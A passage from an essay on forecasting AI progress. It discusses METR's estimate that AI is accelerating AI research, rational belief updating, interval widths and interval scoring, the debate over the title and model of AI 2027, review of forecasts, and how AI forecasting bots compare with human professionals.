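METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This matters because faster progress from a larger computing budget or a single new technique would not compound in the same way. Seven months earlier, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong signs of acceleration in three of four public measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The AI Futures Project took METR's figures to mean that AI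 was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

Lifland and colleagues were surprised because their own model had given this very little chance. Even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest, had put the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%. An observation like that should reduce trust in a model. Suppose a reader had been 80% sure of the model, and had an alternative in mind that gave the observation a 40% chance. By Bayes' rule, trust in the model falls to

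(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 29%

However, the size of the surprise depends on METR's central estimate. At 1.3 times, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

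The team then made new forecasts in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's judgment about which research to pursue gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI could do gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The team also reran their old model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times, which gave a median of February 2027. These methods rely mostly on information from one company, and the last one reuses a model that had just done badly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team wrote that they had hurried and might have made mistakes, but thought these unlikely to change the conclusion.

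*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of progress could imply a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra had joined METR by then but had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. Better algorithms are only one source of progress. If algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggested a figure of around ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

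Each step in this calculation magnifies an error in the starting figure. With a starting figure of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, and the labour figure drops from nine to a little over three. The two starting figures differ because they include different models. METR suggested that benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

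Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. According to Cotra, the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. A reader who adopts the November forecast therefore trusts METR's judgment on the point that matters most. That trust may be justified, since METR had unusual access, but outsiders can't repeat the work the way titotal did with the 2025 model's code.

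In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed only Anthropic's earlier models. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither finding shows when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A faster pace on well-specified tasks also doesn't show how soon AI will be good at choosing what to work on.

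*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's finding should have done so months before. Mowshowitz had expected roughly what METR found, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things and, six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. But he also worried that some people had now revised them too far, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

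### How much a forecast should move

Mowshowitz's complaint, stated precisely, is that a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month already has a reason to raise it today. A rational forecaster's current probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later. The next change can still be more likely to go one way than the other. For example, a small fall may be much more likely than a rise if the rise would be large enough to balance it.

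This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as an automated coder by the end of 2030, but not to a median date. Someone who always gives the event a 5% chance in the coming year has a median about 13.5 years away. If the year passes without the event, the median is still 13.5 years away, so the median date has moved a year later. It will keep moving later until the event happens, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. That makes a long run of moves towards earlier dates more suspicious than a long run towards later ones.

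Lifland's AGI median made such a run, moving from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Five moves in the same direction would happen about one time in 16 if each direction were equally likely. He may have been slow to accept the evidence. In 2021 he had deliberately leaned towards late dates because he thought people working on AI safety tended to believe in early ones. But after April 2025 he moved his median later twice, so anyone who had bet then that his next move would also be earlier would have lost.

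The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how far a rational forecast should move in total. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), they measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. If p₀ is today's probability and p₁ is tomorrow's, the average of p₁ has to equal p₀, and so

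average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁)

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. The two sides are also equal at every later step. Once the event has happened or failed to happen, no uncertainty is left, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀). For a forecast that starts at 20%, this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, including the final jump to 0% or 100%.

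Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a milestone will arrive by a certain date, revises the estimate four times, and then sees the date pass without it.

| Probability | Change | Squared change | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | | | 0.16 |
| 35% | +15 points | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 25% | −10 points | 0.01 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | +25 points | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 30% | −20 points | 0.04 | 0.21 |
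| 0% | −30 points | 0.09 | 0 |

The total is 0.225, about 40% more than 0.16. This could mean the forecaster overreacts to news, but the total also depends on the outcome. If the milestone had arrived after the same earlier revisions, the last change would have been 70 points and the total would have been 0.625.

The rule applies to averages, and individual totals vary widely. A forecaster who stays at 20% until the question resolves gets a total of 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. These totals average 0.16 because the event happens one time in five, and their standard deviation is 0.24. If movement were 50% too high, averaging 0.24 instead of 0.16, it would take about 36 independent questions for the excess to reach twice the standard error.

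Too little movement is also a warning sign. If a forecaster goes from 20% to 100% in eight steps of ten points, the squared changes total 0.08, half of what the rule predicts on average. Many records like that would suggest that forecasters update too slowly, as Mowshowitz suspects of the people who were surprised in November.

Lifland's latest revision shows how little a single case can establish. In August, according to a chart he and his colleagues published, he gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about 18% by the end of 2027. In November he thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. A company that would rather rely on automated researchers alone would hardly need human coders, so his probability for the automated coder by the end of 2027 must have risen above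 50%. A rise from 18% to 50% is a movement of about 0.10, measured as the squared change, and it left him more uncertain whether the coder would arrive by then, since uncertainty is greatest at 50%.

Even a perfectly rational forecaster will sometimes raise a forecast from 18% to 50%. Only 18% of the forecasts that start at 18% can come true, and half of those that reach 50% must come true, so at most 36% can reach 50%. On its own, then, this rise is weak evidence of overreaction, although rising so far within three months should be rarer.

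The AI Futures Project keeps dated copies of its forecasts online, so someone could track each forecaster's probability for the same date across revisions and add up the squared changes. The milestones would have to keep the same definitions, and the August change to assuming maximum speed would need separate treatment. Even then, most of the questions would depend on the same few pieces of news. The METR report changed the forecasts for coders, researchers and AGI in the same week, so those three revisions amount to only one test of how well the forecasters respond to evidence.

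## How wide the intervals should be

A forecaster who has to move a date by years within a few months probably gave too narrow an interval. titotal and the AI Futures Project partly agree that the original AI 2027 model's interval was too narrow, but they disagree about how much wider it should have been. A wider interval is more likely to include the actual date, but one that covers most of a century may not help anyone plan.

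A group's intervals can be too narrow whatever the answer turns out to be. Nicholas Carlini, who drafted the essay on common ground between the AI 2027 team and its critics, asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI. On the question he used as an example, at most half of the intervals could contain the answer. This can happen when people give narrow intervals that don't overlap. If half of them say 10 to 20 and the other half say 30 to 40, no answer can fall within more than half of the intervals.

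Bad luck could explain why so many intervals in the AI Digest survey missed AI revenue, but it can't explain Carlini's example, because no outcome would have fallen inside anywhere near 90% of the readers' intervals. A reader who saw the other answers would have had good reason to widen their own interval before the question resolved.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval (20th to 80th percentile) ran from about 15 to about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent growth might have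 been faster.

Estimating how much faster was the difficult part. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months if growth is exponential. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and got 89 days. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 at these rates gives very different results.

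| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | 40 hours |
| 109 days | 62 hours |
| 89 days | 110 hours |

Cotra's 80th percentile was about what the 4.3-month trend would produce, and below what METR's published estimate implied on the day she wrote. She gave only a 20% chance that the recent trend would continue at that pace or faster.

In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. In May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos and, on the same day, a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still carried that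 notice in August. METR's tasks could show that a model had probably passed the bottom of Cotra's range, but not whether it had passed the top.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had by then added tasks that take people far longer, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It gives the original chart's doubling time as four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to nearly 80 hours by the end of December, twice Cotra's 80th percentile, so her range was very probably too low.

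One result above an 80th percentile is weak evidence of overconfidence, since it should happen one time in five. The width of Cotra's range is stronger evidence. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that it meant those error bars seriously. If the error is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the matching 60% interval spans a factor of about 2.8. Cotra's range, from 15 to 40, spans a factor of 2.7, so she was about as certain of a measurement a year ahead as METR was of one it had just made. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because new models would face many of the same tasks and share some of the error, but a year of unknown growth should still have made her range considerably wider.

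Cotra did better on ten other forecasts for 2026. In each of five areas, she named one task she gave AI an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) judged that AI had completed three of the five easier tasks, counting one probable success, and at most one of the harder ones. With four months left, this was close to the year-end totals expected from well-calibrated forecasts, which were four easier tasks and one harder one. She still thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so a forecaster can be roughly calibrated on yes-or-no questions while underestimating the speed of progress.

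### Noise and uncertain parameters

An interval around an arrival date has to cover errors in the measurements, uncertainty about the numbers in the model, and the chance that the model itself is wrong.

The measurement errors look large. METR (2026) examined in March how its choices affected the results for Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding tasks with public descriptions cut this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public research tasks. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR considered the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction, because it had only about 230 tasks and none were longer than 30 hours.

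The human completion times are uncertain too. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

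Arrival dates depend more on the steady doubling time than on errors in the measured horizons. If every horizon is measured as 2.3 times too long, the forecast date shifts by 1.2 doublings, or about five months when a doubling takes 4.3 months. Even a tenfold error shifts it by only 3.3 doublings, or 14 months. Measurement noise therefore makes it hard to say what today's AI can do but adds fairly little to the uncertainty about a date several years away.

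Uncertain parameters widen the interval further. The reanalysis gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time, and the forecasters disagree about how long a horizon is enough to automate coding. The best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. If it doubles every 3.7 months, it reaches Jurkovic's 2025 requirement of a month and a half of work in April 2028. If it doubles every 5.1 months, it reaches Lifland's requirement of ten years in the autumn of 2031. These two parameters alone spread the date over about three and a half years, so it mattered that AI 2027 kept some of its parameters fixed.

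### Models that disagree

All those dates depend on steady exponential growth. METR prefers an exponential because it fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has not slowed. But METR points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so the exponential's good fit is hardly any evidence against a ceiling that AI has not yet come near.

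Others doubt that equal multiples are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some past growth may have been easier than it looked, although horizons have also grown quickly well beyond 30 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent fast growth will slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, takes up a large share of the available computing power.

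The biggest disagreement is about whether METR's tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. Extending METR's trend with a broader index of AI ability gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

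A factor of 133 is about seven doublings. If real work always lagged behind METR's tasks by that factor, the lag would be about two and a half years at 4.3 months per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and in that case the lag keeps getting longer. He acknowledges several objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would keep an 80% horizon short however good the AI was. Still, METR's new tests also suggest that AI is weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

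Cotra gives a reason to expect the opposite error. Long projects usually break down into shorter tasks, and a project that takes a team many months may be a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might then work on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. More data on today's horizons will not settle the disagreement.

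### A small mixture of models

The effect of this disagreement is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks a fast model and a slow model equally likely to be right. The fast model expects the automated coder in 2 years on average, and the slow one in 12. Each has some spread from measurement noise and from uncertain parameters, expressed below as standard deviations. When the sources of error are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

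total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their averages

The two averages are each 5 years from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 5² = 25.

| Source of width | Fast model | Slow model | Variance in the mixture | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 0.5 years | 1 year | 0.6 | 2% |
| Uncertain parameters | 1 year | 3 years | 5 | 16% |
| Which model is right | | | 25 | 82% |

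If METR could remove all the noise, the overall standard deviation would shrink by about three weeks, from 5.53 years to 5.48. The third source, the choice of model, contributes the most variance because the models' averages are much further apart than the uncertainty within either model. If the averages were only two years apart, the choice of model would contribute about 15% of the variance, and better parameter estimates would help more. In the real debate the models are far apart. Some people expect AI research to be automated in 2027, while others expect humans to remain better at many jobs for decades.

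Gregory Lewis wanted an ensemble that also includes a model of stalled progress. The next table gives the fast model a weight of 50%, the slow model 30% and a stalled model 20%. The entries, again invented, are the chances that the automated coder arrives by the end of each year.

| By the end of | Fast | Slow | Stalled | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 2028 | 60% | 5% | 0% | 31.5% |
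| 2030 | 90% | 15% | 5% | 50.5% |
| 2035 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 2040 | 100% | 75% | 15% | 75.5% |
| 2050 | 100% | 95% | 25% | 83.5% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The fast model alone gives an 80% interval from 2027 to 2030. The mixture's interval also begins in 2027, but it has no end date because the cumulative probability of arrival approaches 90% without ever reaching it. If the stalled model were removed and its weight shared proportionally among the others, the interval would end around 2040. The slower models therefore barely change when the interval begins but almost entirely determine when it ends. They also cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 60% to about 32%, which is more likely to affect a decision made now than the change in the end date.

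The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should have a broad distribution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that a narrow forecast assigns very little probability to an equally well-informed person with a different view being right, although that person is right about half the time. He suggests that simply mixing the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable approach. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

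Ord's argument is a strong one against relying on a single model, but it doesn't show that an interval of almost a century is right. Experts who disagree are not always equally well informed, and a forecaster who has found a serious fault in one model should give it less weight. Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions. Ord's milestone is AI that is doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. That is much more demanding than automating a company's coding. A forecaster who combines forecasts of different milestones will get an interval that is too wide for any of them.

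### Why the late end is longer

The uncertainty in a forecast date would be skewed toward later years even if forecasters were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the speed of progress. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away, and growth is equally likely to be one, three or five doublings a year. The wait is then 10, 3.3 or 2 years. Growing at one doubling a year instead of the expected three adds 6.7 years to the wait, but growing at five shortens it by only 1.3 years. A forecaster who writes "2030, give or take two years" has probably allowed too little time on the late side.

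AI may never reach the milestone, because a war, a lasting ban, or a limit to what current methods can do could stop progress first. A program that extends a growing trend will reach any finite requirement if it runs long enough, so the forecaster has to add the possibility of "never" separately. Including it can change the interval a lot. Removing the 10% for "never" from the mixture and scaling up the rest raises the chance of arrival by 2030 only from about 50% to 56%, but it gives the 80% interval an end date, around 2047.

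### Charging for width and for misses

A forecaster could avoid nearly all misses by giving absurdly wide intervals. Statisticians discourage this with the interval score, which adds a charge for width to a charge for missing. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year by which the interval misses costs as much as ten years of width.

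The size of the penalty rewards forecasters for reporting honest intervals. Moving the late end of an 80% interval one year later always loses the forecaster one point, but it avoids losing ten points if the outcome falls beyond the new end. The move is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of such an outcome is above 10%. The same reasoning applies at the early end, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by leaving exactly a 10% chance outside each end.

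Cotra's forecast would probably have scored better with a wider interval. Horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure distances in doublings. Her 60% interval, from 15 to 40 hours, is 1.4 doublings wide. Its score is that width plus five points for each doubling by which it misses, and lower is better. If the year ends at 80 hours, it misses by one doubling and scores 6.4, while an interval from 10 to 100 hours would score 3.3. If the year had ended at 24 hours, her median, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 1.4 against 3.3. The wider one scores better once the horizon passes about 52 hours.

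A wider interval isn't always better. Suppose three people give 80% intervals for a milestone that then arrives in 2033. The third person's interval is 2029 to 2126, which is Ord's range of 3 to 100 years counted from 2026.

| Interval | Width | Charge for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| 2027–2040 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 2029–2126 | 97 | 0 | 97 |

The widest interval contains the outcome but has the worst score, worse even than the narrow one, which missed by four years. This ranking partly depends on the scale. If we measure the same waits from 2026 in doublings, the narrow interval scores 13.8, the middle one 3.8 and the widest 5.1, so the widest does much better than the narrow one. The middle interval scores best on both scales. But one arrival can't show that Ord was wrong to be so uncertain. For someone who believes his distribution, the narrow interval is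 a very poor choice, because half the probability lies after 2038 and every further year of delay adds ten points to its score.

The score also can't handle an outcome of "never", because there is no distance between "never" and a date. For a milestone that might not arrive, forecasters can instead give the probability that it arrives by each of several fixed dates, as in the mixture table. Each date is then scored as a yes-or-no question.

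### What a very wide forecast is good for

Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's AI timeline distribution from early 2026 to a policymaker. It peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. He expects the policymaker to conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers this a pretty good summary, though it undersells the forecast. By his reading, the distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government can use these numbers, because a 28% chance within one term is well above the break-even probability of many cheap precautions, and the 24% chance of arrival after those three terms is a reason not to spend everything now.

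Ord used his own forecast to think about whether to write a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He could weigh this decision even though his interval spanned 97 years. An interval that wide would be useless to a ministry deciding whether a new power grid for AI should be ready by 2040 or 2060.

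Wide forecasts are also easy to abuse. Ord fears that ministers who hear that many dates are credible will pick the one they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that outcome credible too. A wide distribution also doesn't require people to divide their effort evenly over the years. Ord accepts that work on AI safety may be more neglected now than later, which would make early work more valuable, and he advises governments to hedge more against early arrival.

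### Reporting the forecast

A forecaster should publish the whole distribution, because two forecasts with the same median can call for different decisions. A short list of probabilities by date is enough if it includes the chance of "never". For the mixture above, the list would be 15% by the end of 2027, 32% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 67% by 2035, 84% by 2050 and 10% never. A planner with a 2028 deadline could use that list directly, but would have to guess the probability for 2028 if given only an 80% interval of "2027 to never".

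The forecast also needs to define its milestone clearly enough for someone to judge whether it has happened. "AGI by 2030" could refer to Ord's transformative AI or to something that a recent Nature article said already exists.

A forecast's probability should be reported with its conditions. In November Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives such an event a 60% chance if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. If a newspaper reported the 60% without its condition, readers would think the forecaster considered the event clearly more likely than not, when the overall probability is slightly below even odds.

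Forecasters should give and label the mode and the median separately. The mixture's most likely year is 2028, with 16.5%, but its median is late in 2030. The AI Futures Project added a note about the difference between mode and median to the AI 2027 website in November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario went online. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, so a forecaster who names the mode should also state the chance that the year will pass without the event.

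## What forecasters should do when their best work is imprecise

A forecaster can report a distribution carefully, with its conditions and its chance of "never", even if the model behind it is weak. Lifland knew that parts of his model were weak and published it anyway. In his reply to titotal, he explained that he wanted people to see how the team had reached the dates in AI 2027, flaws included, so that they could criticize the reasoning. He also wanted to give other forecasters something to build on.

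The first reason has held up well, since titotal could find the faults only because the code was public. The second reason has less support so far, since the most obvious successor to the model is the team's own later one. Lifland also wrote that building the model had changed the forecasters' minds, and that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 largely because of it, but they could have had that benefit without publishing anything.

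titotal doesn't object to publishing toy models and considers them a useful exercise. The complaint is that the authors treated a toy model as rigorous research, attached it to a short story and promoted the two together on podcasts. A casual reader who saw the graphs would assume that the dates were well-founded extrapolations.

Lifland answered that the website called the scenario a best guess and compared the task to predicting a third world war. But he conceded that the timelines supplement had no prominent warning about how many of its inputs were judgment calls. He had hesitated to add one because he feared that readers outside his circle would then dismiss the forecast as useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. This is the weakest part of his defence, because readers need to know how the forecast was made if knowing would make them trust it less.

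The story can be justified separately from the model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are valuable even when each is unlikely. That seems right, but the story and the model can make each other seem more credible than either is. One LessWrong commenter read the supplement as a check that the story didn't contradict known trends, rather than as the source of its dates. If *AI 2027* had labelled the supplement that way, titotal would have had less to criticize. The check would still have been weak, because titotal's six curves suggest that some reasonable-sounding trend fits almost any story.

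titotal declined to publish a rival forecast, partly out of concern that precise yearly forecasts would "only cement overconfidence". That avoids misleading anyone with false precision, but it also means that nobody can ever score titotal's expectations against Lifland's.

### The name "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" was named with the help of a survey among its authors. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He later wrote that, of his top three, only the third would have been better than the name they used.

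When AI 2027 came out, each author gave at least a 20% chance to a superhuman coder by 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%, so they all thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without one. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland defended the choice of 2027 because a later date would have required rewriting, and because he considered the mode about as good a choice as the median.

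Critics feared that events would seem to refute the warning shortly before people needed it. Lifland sympathized and thought it plausible that the team should have set the story over a longer period. Another commenter argued that the title hardly mattered, because nobody would object to it if AI were advancing dramatically by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it weren't. This overlooks the case in which progress is fast but the milestone comes in 2029 or 2030. In 2025, the team itself thought that case quite likely.

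People had a similar argument about titotal's title, which called the models "bad". thezvi quotes Neel Nanda's defence that many people read only the title, so it has to convey the main point. By that standard, "AI 2027" was a poor title because it conveyed a date its authors didn't expect.

Kokotajlo was reluctant to rename the scenario, but said the team was working on another of about the same size, "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median at the time. Two scenarios set in different years would show readers the spread of dates better than a new name. The original name may also turn out to be accurate, since in November 2026 the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. Even if it does, it would still have been a misleading summary of their views in April 2025.

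### Who should check the work

The economist Tyler Cowen thought titotal's critique supported what he had been saying for years, that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling" (*Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, Marginal Revolution, 2025). The episode supports the demand for peer review better than the demand for formal modeling, because AI 2027 already had a formal model and most of the faults titotal found were in it.

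Mowshowitz called Cowen's demand absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote on thezvi, meaning that titotal's public critique had done the job of a journal's reviewers. He considers traditional peer review completely broken. Because titotal had ignored the forecast until it became popular, Mowshowitz concluded that authors who want a careful review must first attract attention.

A commenter who replied to Mowshowitz objected that if a forecast has to become popular before anyone reviews it, most people will see it before the review exists. Most readers lack the time and expertise to check the method, so they see many pages of supplements and assume that the authors know what they are doing. Few will ever read the critique. A journal's reviewers report before publication, and an independent editor decides whether the authors' corrections are good enough. With public criticism,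 the authors decide that for themselves. The commenter added that a journal's review doesn't prevent public criticism afterwards.

The commenter is right that the order matters. But journals are slow, and a forecast that had spent a year in review would have started from outdated time horizons. More readers before launch might not have helped either, since none of the hundreds who reviewed AI 2027 seems to have had the job of testing the code. A forecasting group could pay one outsider to spend a few weeks testing the code before launch and publish the outsider's report with the forecast. titotal similarly asked Lifland and Arepo to look for errors in the critique before it went online.

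### Paying people to find mistakes

The AI Futures Project already pays for corrections after publication, and the practice has worked well. It paid $1,000 to titotal and Peter Johnson for corrections showing that the median of its time-horizon method was nearly two years too early. The payments also show critics that the project wants to hear about mistakes, which may be worth more than the money.

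The money is small for the work involved. titotal's critique was almost as long as the document it criticized. The authors also judge which errors deserve a reward. That works for a bug anyone can reproduce, but not for a complaint that the whole structure of a model lacks justification, which the authors are likely to see as a difference of opinion. A larger prize with an independent judge would solve some of these problems, especially if it opened before the forecast was public.

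### How well AI systems forecast

Fixing a model's mistakes may leave its range of dates as wide as before. A more skilled forecaster might narrow it, and AI systems have recently become very good at standard forecasting questions.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their scores on other questions, and hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

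100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

Zero means that the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for each season.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
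| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The best individual people still have an edge. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

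The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result on ForecastBench, which it runs. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute warns that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

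Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat market prices. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they received, and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

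The superforecasters didn't clearly beat the market price on this test either, so it is a poor way to distinguish them from AI. But whether an AI system copies market prices matters a great deal for AI timelines, because no market has a long record of pricing such distant events correctly, and a system that does well by following good prices would have nothing reliable to follow.

The questions also differ from timeline questions in time span and format. All those in the spring Metaculus series, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, resolved within a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, whereas a timeline forecast is a whole distribution. Metaculus does include numerical questions. Today's AI forecasters have no track record on five- or ten-year forecasts because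 they haven't existed that long. Researchers can't easily test them on old questions because they may have learned the answers in training.

Early results from forecasting AI progress are poor. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November.

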